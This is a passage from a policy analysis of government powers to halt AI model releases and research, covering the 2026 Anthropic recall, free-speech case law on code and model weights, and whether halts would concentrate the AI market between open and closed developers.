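The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that even indirect use might count as a deemed export, such as when a company's foreign employee or contractor used an internal tool that passed requests to a restricted model. It suggested that companies identify which users and offices had access and record when they suspended it. A university following the same advice would have had to check its students' immigration status and examine every research group's software. Many administrators would have found it easier to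 ban the model for everyone.

No university had to do this, because Anthropic switched both models off for all users. The company's own foreign staff were barred from Mythos 5 for two weeks, until the exemption of 26 June. Outside researchers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. No foreign researcher is known to have lost a job or left the country because of the order.

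The uncertainty may have mattered more than the interruption. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reported that a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the administration on 18 June to ask why it had acted and whether other companies should expect similar treatment. A research group choosing a model for a two-year project faces the same question. It can sensibly guard against a halt by building its experiments on downloaded weights, which nobody can switch off. The order may therefore have pushed some researchers towards open models without reducing how much research they do.

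### The instruction to the government's own testers

Before the recall, officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, to stop publishing. Krikorian's article on the recall implies that they silenced CAISI as part of the same action, but the Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June, three days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's report, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June.

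The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but later accounts support it. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) released his letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd praised the unit's public work on security weaknesses in the open models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* states that the administration stopped the reports in June. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, so the pause had apparently lasted five months.

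CAISI's staff received an instruction and did not have to guess what was allowed, so this was not a chilling effect. Officials also did not need a halt power, since a government can always tell its own laboratory not to publish. But outside researchers lost a source of test results, some of which relied on access to unreleased models that no university has. The instruction also gives them reason to doubt that officials who halt a model will publish their evidence for the halt.

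### What companies withhold without any order

AI companies have voluntarily withheld a great deal. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the model's size, design, training data or training computation. More than a year later, the California legislature's analysts still had to rely on leaked figures for the amount of data OpenAI had used. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos preview only to a limited group of companies and organisations, according to Gizmodo, although no order required it to do so.

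Developers of open-weight models are also inconsistent about disclosure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, a page describing the model, but a quarter had no specific fields for safety information. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's outputs. The amount of documentation depended on the company and was almost unrelated to a model's popularity. These figures come from a single date, so they cannot show whether disclosure has become worse since 2023.

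Commercial rivalry explains much of this secrecy. Legal caution about matters such as copyright in training data may explain some of it, but that has nothing to do with halt powers. In other cases companies withhold information to protect the public. By late May 2026, according to Krikorian, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws that its Mythos preview had found in 281 open-source projects, but only 97, about 6 per cent, had patches. Publishing full details of the rest would have helped attackers.

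A similar problem arose in cryptography. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal model's findings on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December that separate discoveries about the cryptography now in use remained unpublished, although they had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems. No halt order is known to have kept those discoveries secret. Academic cryptographers might also have waited, since publishing an attack before people can replace the vulnerable systems could do serious harm.

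So far, companies' own choices have kept more research unpublished than halt powers have. OpenAI has left out basic facts about its models for years, whereas the June order interrupted access for less than three weeks and is not known to have stopped any paper. The largest identifiable loss on the government's side is CAISI's reports. This comparison makes the law look somewhat better than it should, because readers can see when a technical report omits a model's size but cannot see the papers that worried researchers decided not to write. It is also no guide to the effect of a broad ban on research, which the United States has not tried.

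Corporate secrecy strengthens the chilling argument in one respect. When the leading companies publish less, other scientists depend more on universities and open developers, who can least afford legal advice about a vague rule.

### Whether clearer rules would reduce the chill

The NZ Herald reported that virologists and biosafety experts disagreed about which experiments were worth the risk but largely agreed that the federal review was too opaque and too slow. The 2017 policy had already made the scope clearer by replacing the list of three viruses with a test of whether an experiment was likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It also exempted surveillance and vaccine development. Baric's mouse-adapted virus would probably not have needed review under that definition.

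Yet scientists kept shelving proposals. Some objected that nobody can "reasonably anticipate" the properties of a pathogen that does not exist yet, since the experiment is meant to discover them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* replies that any review before an experiment has to rely on prediction. The proposed superintelligence ban is based on capability, so AI developers would face the same difficulty.

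The procedure was the other problem. When the 2017 policy appeared, Tom Inglesby, who directed a health-security centre at Johns Hopkins, complained that it did not explain how reviewers would weigh risks against benefits. Sutton's project satisfied the committee but still lost its funding. A clear definition is of limited use to researchers who do not know who will decide, by when and on what grounds. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give developers more of this information, partly through written findings and a quick hearing.

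The White House's voluntary testing framework does much worse. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Officials still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, but a lawyer advising a developer of such models cannot check that without the text.

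Clear rules can also be too broad. The 2014 pause clearly covered Baric's mouse experiments, and the work stopped. Researchers in that position need a fast way to get an exemption, especially in AI, where a decision that takes a year may arrive after newer models have replaced the one they wanted to study. Legislators could set a deadline after which a project may go ahead unless officials have objected in writing. The regulator would then need enough expert staff to meet the deadline. Otherwise, it might let a dangerous project through or object to every proposal it had not had time to review.

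## Free speech and academic freedom as legal limits

Opponents of halt powers also object on principle. There is little evidence so far that halts have chilled AI research, but a halt could violate researchers' rights without doing measurable damage. A government that bans a scientist's paper without good reason wrongs the scientist, even if hardly anyone would have read the paper. Conversely, a funding cut can severely damage a field without violating anyone's right to speak.

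The argument from rights is that publishing research, code or model weights is a form of expression, and that a government may stop expression in advance only in extreme cases and under strict procedures. Halt powers would let officials stop a publication because they judged a model dangerous, so on this view most uses of these powers would be unlawful, whatever their benefits. Defenders of halt powers reply that weights operate as a machine and don't convey a message, and that AI may be one of those extreme cases. They can add that many halts would restrict what companies train or sell, not what people publish.

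In the United States the argument rests on the First Amendment, which forbids laws abridging freedom of speech. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, is unconstitutional. The Constitution does not mention academic freedom, which is scholars' freedom to choose what they study, teach and publish without political interference. But Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find broad precedent that the First Amendment protects it. They favour government restrictions on dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this obstacle.

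Mark and Scher expect courts to apply different tests to a ban on particular research and to a licensing system for models. To ban research findings, the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A licensing system could survive with less proof of danger if it had adequate procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed time limit and a prompt court decision. It also made the censor responsible for going to court and proving the case.

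### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 The Progressive, a magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, said all his information came from unclassified sources. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

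In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing the technical passages of an article about the hydrogen bomb. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom but that a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

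The order lasted only a few months. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources that revealed the secret. The government classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another letter disclosed the secret, the government gave up. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), so no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. Morland's article appeared that November.

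Warren's comparison of mistakes fits the case for halting open-weight releases, because nobody can recall published weights. But on its own it would justify almost any restraint, since officials would only have to describe a large enough catastrophe. Warren had stronger grounds, because the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the design was not in the public literature and the Atomic Energy Act expressly prohibited disclosing such data. Warren called the statute the "most vital" difference from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. He wrote that he could have issued the order even without the statute. Another judge might not go that far, and Congress has passed no comparable secrecy law for AI research.

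### Encryption code

In the 1990s the US government controlled encryption software as a munition, because foreign targets could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it, along with its source code (the human-readable text of the program). The State Department told him he needed a licence for both, and dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

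The Ninth Circuit, one of the regional appeals courts just below the Supreme Court, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could also control a computer, but the majority did not accept that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove its free-speech protection.

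The judges then found the licensing rules procedurally inadequate. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review a final refusal. The judges added that such wide discretion leads people to censor themselves even if officials never abuse it. A researcher who challenges a licensing system therefore need not prove how much work it has stopped.

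The victory was narrower than its reputation suggests. The judges ruled only on source code as cryptographers used it, and expressed no opinion on machine-readable object code. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never did, so the opinion is not binding, though other courts still cite it.

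Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same controls because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. He also worried that he might have to exclude foreign students from his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The Commerce Department told him he could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence to export an electronic version.

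The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. The ruling still stands, but it did not give Junger the right to post his programs. The judges wrote that courts should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would still have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were lawful because the Commerce Department had amended the regulations in the meantime.

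The newest appellate ruling is less favourable to publishers of code. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for making guns with 3D printers, challenged a New Jersey law against giving such files to unlicensed people. In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that nobody uses, or intends to use, to express anything. To decide whether code is covered, judges must examine its technical nature, its actual use, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what it communicates (von Sohsten, *Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The court did not apply this test to the gun files, because the company had not supplied enough facts about how people used them. In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, U.S. Supreme Court docket, 2026).

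### Are weights more like a text or a machine?

No court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) makes the best case that it does not. A programmer can read a short program and understand the idea behind it, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading a list of weights. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them. Weights do contain information about the model, but every object contains information about itself. Rozenshtein borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr: handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

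Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Restricting weights might violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, just as the government cannot ban a video game because its object code is unreadable. The First Amendment would apply if someone posted weights to protest regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

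Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues the opposite for language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He contends that weights are data, not instructions. They encode patterns from a huge collection of human writing, and developers exercise judgement when they choose and weight that writing. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's. The Supreme Court has held that compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive, even when algorithms do much of the compiling. If Paradis is right, a law aimed at language models would face strict scrutiny, so the government would need a compelling reason for the law and would have to tailor it narrowly to that reason.

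Paradis also has a good answer to the complaint that nobody can read weights, which is that nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either. But software turns that data back into the picture the photographer took, whereas a language model can produce answers that its developer never saw and would reject. Paradis acknowledges this difference but doubts that it matters under existing law. It probably should matter, because the link between what the developer wanted to express and what the user receives is much weaker than with a photograph.

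Rozenshtein's argument fits commercial releases better than academic ones. Some researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and others need them to check a published result. Under the Third Circuit's test, courts consider how people use code, so a court could protect a small model that a university posts with a paper but not a similar file that a company distributes as a product. A university that wanted this protection would need evidence from researchers who use weights for these purposes. Bernstein won partly because he submitted such evidence about source code, and Defense Distributed lost because it had not.

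Mark and Scher agree with Rozenshtein about weights, but they think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect, but the ruling actually left that question open.

### Published information and fundamental research

Export law protects open science even if model weights are not speech. The regulations generally do not apply to unclassified technology and software that has been published, including on a website open to everyone. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. An American professor can therefore publish a paper on chip design without checking which foreigners will read it.

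The research exclusion covers only results that the researchers intend to publish, and they can lose it if they accept a sponsor's restrictions on publication. It also does not free them from controls on the tools they use. A university could publish its findings about a restricted AI model and still need a licence to let a foreign student work with it.

Officials can also narrow these exclusions without asking Congress, as they did for encryption. According to the opinion in Bernstein's case, they expanded the definition of an export to include posting encryption software online, and several exceptions for other software, including those for public software and fundamental research, did not apply to it. Americans can also read what is posted online, so this export rule restricted speech within the United States.

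The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, left the publication exclusion in place by exempting published weights. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except for models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since controlling those would have achieved little. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, shortly before companies had to comply.

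*The open weight paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares this policy to restricting access to a factory while its blueprints are online. The comparison is fair when an open model and a closed model have similar abilities. But the exemption made sense for models that were already public, because a licence requirement could not have retrieved them. Courts have not decided whether free-speech protection for code extends to model weights, so the article is too confident in describing it as a genuine barrier to restricting them.

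Commerce could try to stop an open release by sending the developer an is-informed letter while the weights were still private. It would argue that the weights remained controlled technology until publication. The developer would reply that the law lets people publish unclassified technology without a licence. The developer seems to have the better argument, because officials had to write special rules before they could control the online posting of encryption software. Commerce would probably need a similar rule for weights.

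If Commerce wrote one, a court might have to decide whether weights are speech. If it decided they are, the government's procedures would matter a great deal. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which took effect immediately and gave no facts to justify it, would compare badly with what the Supreme Court required in *Freedman*. An order under the July text of the FRONTIER Act would compare better, because it would have a time limit, a quick hearing and court review. The Act would not make the government start the court case itself, as *Freedman* did, but judges disagree about whether every licensing system must meet that requirement.

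### Three test cases

Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper on a cheaper way to train large models, and officials fear it will help a hostile state. The student would have strong protection. The paper consists of prose and equations for human readers, and the State Department eventually gave up its claim over Bernstein's paper. Export law would normally not cover it either. A government that wanted to suppress it would probably need a new secrecy law and evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That would be hard to show, because somebody would still have to obtain the chips, train a model and misuse it. Warren accepted that helping another country build a bomb sooner was enough harm, but the article in that case described the weapon itself.

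The student has much less protection against a ban on running the experiment. A limit on the size of training runs restricts what a laboratory does with its computers, but anyone can still write about larger runs. The draft treaty on superintelligence would restrict research itself, and it is harder to defend in an American court wherever it forbids people to share an idea.

Weights posted by a university research group are the hardest case. If the group did the work as open research and always intended to publish, the export exclusions should protect the weights until the Commerce Department changes those exclusions. The group could support a First Amendment claim by showing that other scientists use the weights to replicate and extend its results. The government would answer that anyone else could download them for other purposes. Even if a court treated the weights as speech, it could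 uphold a ban aimed at what the model does. The Second Circuit took this approach in 2001, when it accepted that the First Amendment protected a program for unlocking DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it.

Marginal risk would then matter legally as well as practically, because the standard in *Junger* would require the government to show that its restriction would reduce the danger. The government would struggle to show this if a similar model were already available for download, but it would have a much better case if the university's model offered a new and dangerous ability.

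The university might also lose in practice before any court reached these questions. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let Defense Distributed post its gun files while its lawsuit continued, because nobody could recall them if the government later won. The same reasoning would apply to model weights. The government settled in 2018, three years after the company sued, and von Sohsten recounts that a State Department spokesman said the Justice Department had expected to lose on free-speech grounds. A three-year delay would leave an AI model obsolete, so a university could have a good legal claim and still lose most of the value of publishing.

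In the third case, officials order a company to switch off a hosted model that researchers are using. The exclusion for published material does not apply, because the company has kept the weights private. The company could argue that remote access is not an export, a question that Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June order left unresolved. Users could claim a right to create and receive speech with the model's help. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with language models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, went further after the June order and argued that freedom of expression requires access to such tools. It accepted, however, that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules.

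A user's free-speech claim against the recall of a model is weaker than an author's right to publish. Users can still write what they like, usually with another model, and a safety recall does not target any opinion. Academic freedom does not clearly help either. It protects a scholar's choice of subject but does not guarantee access to a company's product, which the company could withdraw for its own reasons. The free-speech argument is stronger if officials switch off a model to punish its developer for criticising them. A federal judge found that kind of retaliation in the Pentagon's separate action against Anthropic.

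### Scientific freedom in Europe

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects research, stating that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and requiring respect for academic freedom. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice relied partly on this article when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had pushed the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna. A European university could therefore defend the open release of a model's weights as research, without first proving that the weights are speech.

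But the Charter permits restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a genuine public interest and are necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, examines prior restraints with particular care but, unlike American courts, does not presume them unlawful. If the European Commission ordered a university to withdraw an open model under the AI Act, judges would probably focus on whether a milder measure, such as a delay for testing, would have been enough.

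## The claim that halts would concentrate AI in a few closed companies

Many investors and open-weights advocates expect government powers to halt AI releases and research, even if courts uphold them, to leave advanced AI with a few closed companies. They give four reasons. First, following rules costs money, and small developers have less of it. Second, officials find it easier to approve a model that its developer can still withdraw, and closed companies have better lobbyists. Third, investors avoid products that a government can switch off. Fourth, when a government stops a release, the company that built the model can keep using it while everyone else goes without.

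Few companies sold leading closed models even before any government halted one. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, counted four substantive providers. Many more companies published open models in 2025, but the newsletter described adoption of those models as "brutally concentrated" too. Since halt powers did not cause this concentration, their opponents have to argue that halts would increase it.

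### Compliance costs

In a letter to Senator Wiener, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that SB 1047 would increase concentration in the AI market "to the benefit of big tech". It wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", whereas start-ups would have to pay for outside counsel. The firm was defending its own portfolio, since it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers, some of them open-source.

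Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's budget. Suppose that audits, safety protocols and legal advice cost $3 million a year. That is 3 per cent of a $100 million annual budget and 0.03 per cent of a $10 billion one. But an extra 3 per cent would seldom decide whether a company could compete, and a developer below the legal threshold would pay nothing. The firm itself noted in a footnote that even well-funded AI start-ups spend most of their money on computing power, which is a much larger expense.

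Andreessen Horowitz doubted that SB 1047's threshold of $100 million would protect start-ups. It claimed that the training costs of even early-stage companies routinely exceeded this, and noted that several companies in its portfolio had raised more. But the bill counted the cost of training a single model, while a start-up also spends its funds on staff, failed experiments and serving customers. The firm also expected ever larger training runs to bring many start-ups within the law. It listed Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4 as models that had already passed 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's level for fine-tuned models, but none of these came from an early-stage company.

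Later laws protect small developers better, since SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The most exposed companies are those that have raised enough to train a frontier model but earn little from it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop such a company's model for 45 days with a provisional order and for another 90 with a final one. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell would lose about $90 million over those 135 days, while Anthropic or OpenAI could keep operating on income from their existing models. The risk of delay therefore supports the concentration argument better than legal fees do, and an exemption from paperwork would not reduce that risk.

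### Approval and lobbying

In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) argued that officials would be slower to allow new levels of capability in open models than in closed ones, because closed models are easier to secure and their developers have "far more effective lobbying". The article appeared on 12 July, when Washington was discussing restrictions on open models. Lambert thought the most likely outcome within six months was a ban or an indefinite delay for any open model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2.

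The point about security is sound, because officials can still correct a mistake about a closed model. But if they acted on it by approving each new closed model while holding open models to a fixed level of capability, open models would fall another month behind every month.

The prediction about lobbying has been less accurate. Lambert complained that open models had no central economic champion, but twelve days later Nvidia published the open-weights letter, with Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Even a small company may have had some influence. According to Lambert's article, Reflection AI, an American start-up that had not yet launched a public model, told officials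 in June that their testing framework should exempt open models on the basis of their capabilities. By August, officials were telling companies that the framework did exempt open-weight models, though it is not known whether Reflection influenced that decision.

Lambert's six months run until mid-January 2027, but there has been no ban so far. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in the introduction to the company's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published those of its Ergo model on 1 December.

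### What investors feared and what they bought

Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that businesses relying on a model "may suddenly lose access" if California's attorney general had it shut down. In June 2026 the export-control letter caused Anthropic's customers to lose access suddenly. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that federal control over releases was "hugely bearish" for investors. He predicted "re-rating pressure", meaning that investors would value AI companies less highly if officials could delay their best products.

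Others were less alarmed. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, worried about the pace of progress, which he attributed to laboratories constantly overtaking one another. Both wanted to know in advance when a halt might happen, but neither objected to halts as such.

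Anthropic is the clearest test of Kedrosky's prediction, because the government halted it. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion on 28 May, two weeks before the order. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, above the expected range. That price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering raised about $93.5 billion and that seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. About $117.6 billion of the total went to Anthropic, and the rest to existing shareholders. If the $1.5 trillion includes this new money, as such valuations usually do, the existing business was worth about $1.38 trillion, 43 per cent more than in May.

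The order may still have lowered Anthropic's valuation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) noted that the valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had reduced its target to $1.25 trillion. These figures don't establish why expectations fell, and much else happened between June and November. But the 18-day recall did not scare investors away from Anthropic.

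A giant's share sale is weak evidence of whether start-ups can raise money, and no known study compares funding for AI start-ups before and after the June order. Some signs suggest that businesses built on open models kept growing. Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, said in November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models, more than twice as much as in the summer. Lambert (2026), who reported the figure in *How big is the open model economy today?*, also warned that start-ups release such numbers partly for marketing.

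The investors' premise also has a logical problem, because a government can switch off closed models, but a recall can do little to businesses that already use an open model's published weights. An investor who feared recalls should therefore prefer start-ups that run on downloaded weights, which would make the market less concentrated. The premise implies more concentration only if investors are more afraid that officials will block the release of open models. Kedrosky and Pincus did not distinguish between these two dangers in their comments to Axios.

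Some large investors also supported both open models and Anthropic, a leading closed developer. The seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. At least four of them had signed the open-weights letter in July.

### What bond prices reveal

Bond markets offer less direct evidence. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined how yields on long-term US government bonds moved around the release of AI models. A bond's yield is the annual return its buyers receive, and it depends partly on their expectations. In theory, people who expect to be much richer, or who expect the world to end, demand a higher yield before they will lend because they have less reason to save.

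The study covers 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It extends work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who looked almost entirely at closed models. Björkegren first compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after it. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the movements cancelled out.

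Releases often came so close together that their 31-day windows overlapped. Björkegren dealt with this by estimating

Δy_t = Σ_i Σ_s α_s · 1[t = t_i + s] + μ + ε_t

Here Δy_t is the change in the yield on day t, and t_i is the day model i was released. The number s runs from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, and the indicator 1[…] equals one when day t falls s days from that release. The constant μ is the normal daily trend, α_s is the average extra movement s days from a release, and ε_t is the unexplained remainder. The sum of the α_s is the total movement around a release. Björkegren estimated these separately for open and closed models and found the same pattern, with slightly larger effects. Corporate bonds behaved similarly.

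These results could mean that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, which is one of several possibilities Björkegren lists. Another is that companies borrow more when they can build their own systems from open weights. The release dates might also have coincided with unrelated market news. The difference between open and closed releases held up best in further tests, while the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend.

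The size of the effects is another reason for caution. Andrews and Farboodi's estimates imply that a few mostly closed releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points in total, a very large effect when the average yield was about 4.25 per cent.

Share prices would be more informative than bonds for the concentration argument. If open models took business from the big closed developers, shares in American technology companies closely associated with AI should do worse after an open release. Björkegren found hints of this, but the results were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. The study suggests that investors treat open and closed models differently, but it cannot show how a halt would affect either, because no government halted a model during the period. The sample also omits Moonshot and Z.ai, which have since become leading open developers. Björkegren advises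 an economics institute at Microsoft, which signed the open-weights letter.

### How much of the market is open

Open models handle most of the traffic on some of the services that developers use to reach AI models. OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies, processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026), six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of them, or 53 per cent. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Mozilla reported that in August eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. According to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026), open-weight models processed 56 per cent of tokens that month on a similar service run by the web-hosting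 company Vercel, their first majority there.

These figures exaggerate the position of open models in the wider market. As Yicai Global pointed out, OpenRouter's count leaves out AI companies' own programming interfaces, cloud platforms and consumer apps, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do most of their business. It also leaves out the mostly open models that companies run on their own machines, but that probably distorts the count less than leaving out ChatGPT. The large cloud companies could supply much of the missing data, but Lambert has not seen them publish usage by type of model, and he considers all current measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

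Token share is also a poor measure of revenue, because closed companies can keep most of the revenue even when open models handle most of the tokens. Björkegren cites two papers that found open models cost 70 to 90 per cent less than closed models of equal ability. If that discount applied to all of Vercel's traffic, open models would have received only 11 to 28 per cent of the spending for handling 56 per cent of the tokens.

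The open side of the market has its own dominant company, DeepSeek. Two of its models accounted for 80 trillion of OpenRouter's tokens in that November week, or 38 per cent of everything on the platform. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* had only one American open-weight model in the top ten, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in ninth place. A halt power that applied only to American developers would have little effect on these shares, but one that kept Chinese models out of the United States would remove most of the competition that the figures show.

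### How far open models trail

A halt could also concentrate AI by widening the gap in ability between open and closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that gap in days. He took each major open model's score on a common index on the day its weights became public, then looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
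|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The best open model has stayed roughly two to four months behind the leading models since mid-2024, with no clear trend. On 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared since the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

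The gap had been much wider in the early days of chatbots. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined the results of four tests into one score, which was 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 39.9 for Meta's Llama 2, the leading open model. In a similar comparison for late 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. The two periods have different scales because SemiAnalysis set each period's best result to 100, but the relative gap had almost disappeared.

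Other estimates put open models a little further behind than Raschka's does. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure may be closer to the real gap in ability.

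A single index can also make a model look better than it is. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a different index when Moonshot first offered it through its own service in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever scored so well against frontier models. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro only equalled Fable 5.1.

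A 90-day halt on Kimi K3.1 Pro would have raised its lag at release from 64 days to 154. That is a serious lag, but shorter than that of Amazon's Ergo, which no government is known to have halted. One temporary order would therefore matter less than ordinary differences between developers. Repeated orders or a fixed limit on what open models may do would matter much more.

Halting closed models has the opposite effect on concentration. While Fable 5 was offline in June, open developers kept publishing. Review before release also delays closed models, while the voluntary framework appears to leave open ones alone. So far, American halts and reviews have mainly burdened the closed companies that were expected to benefit from them.

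### The charge of regulatory capture

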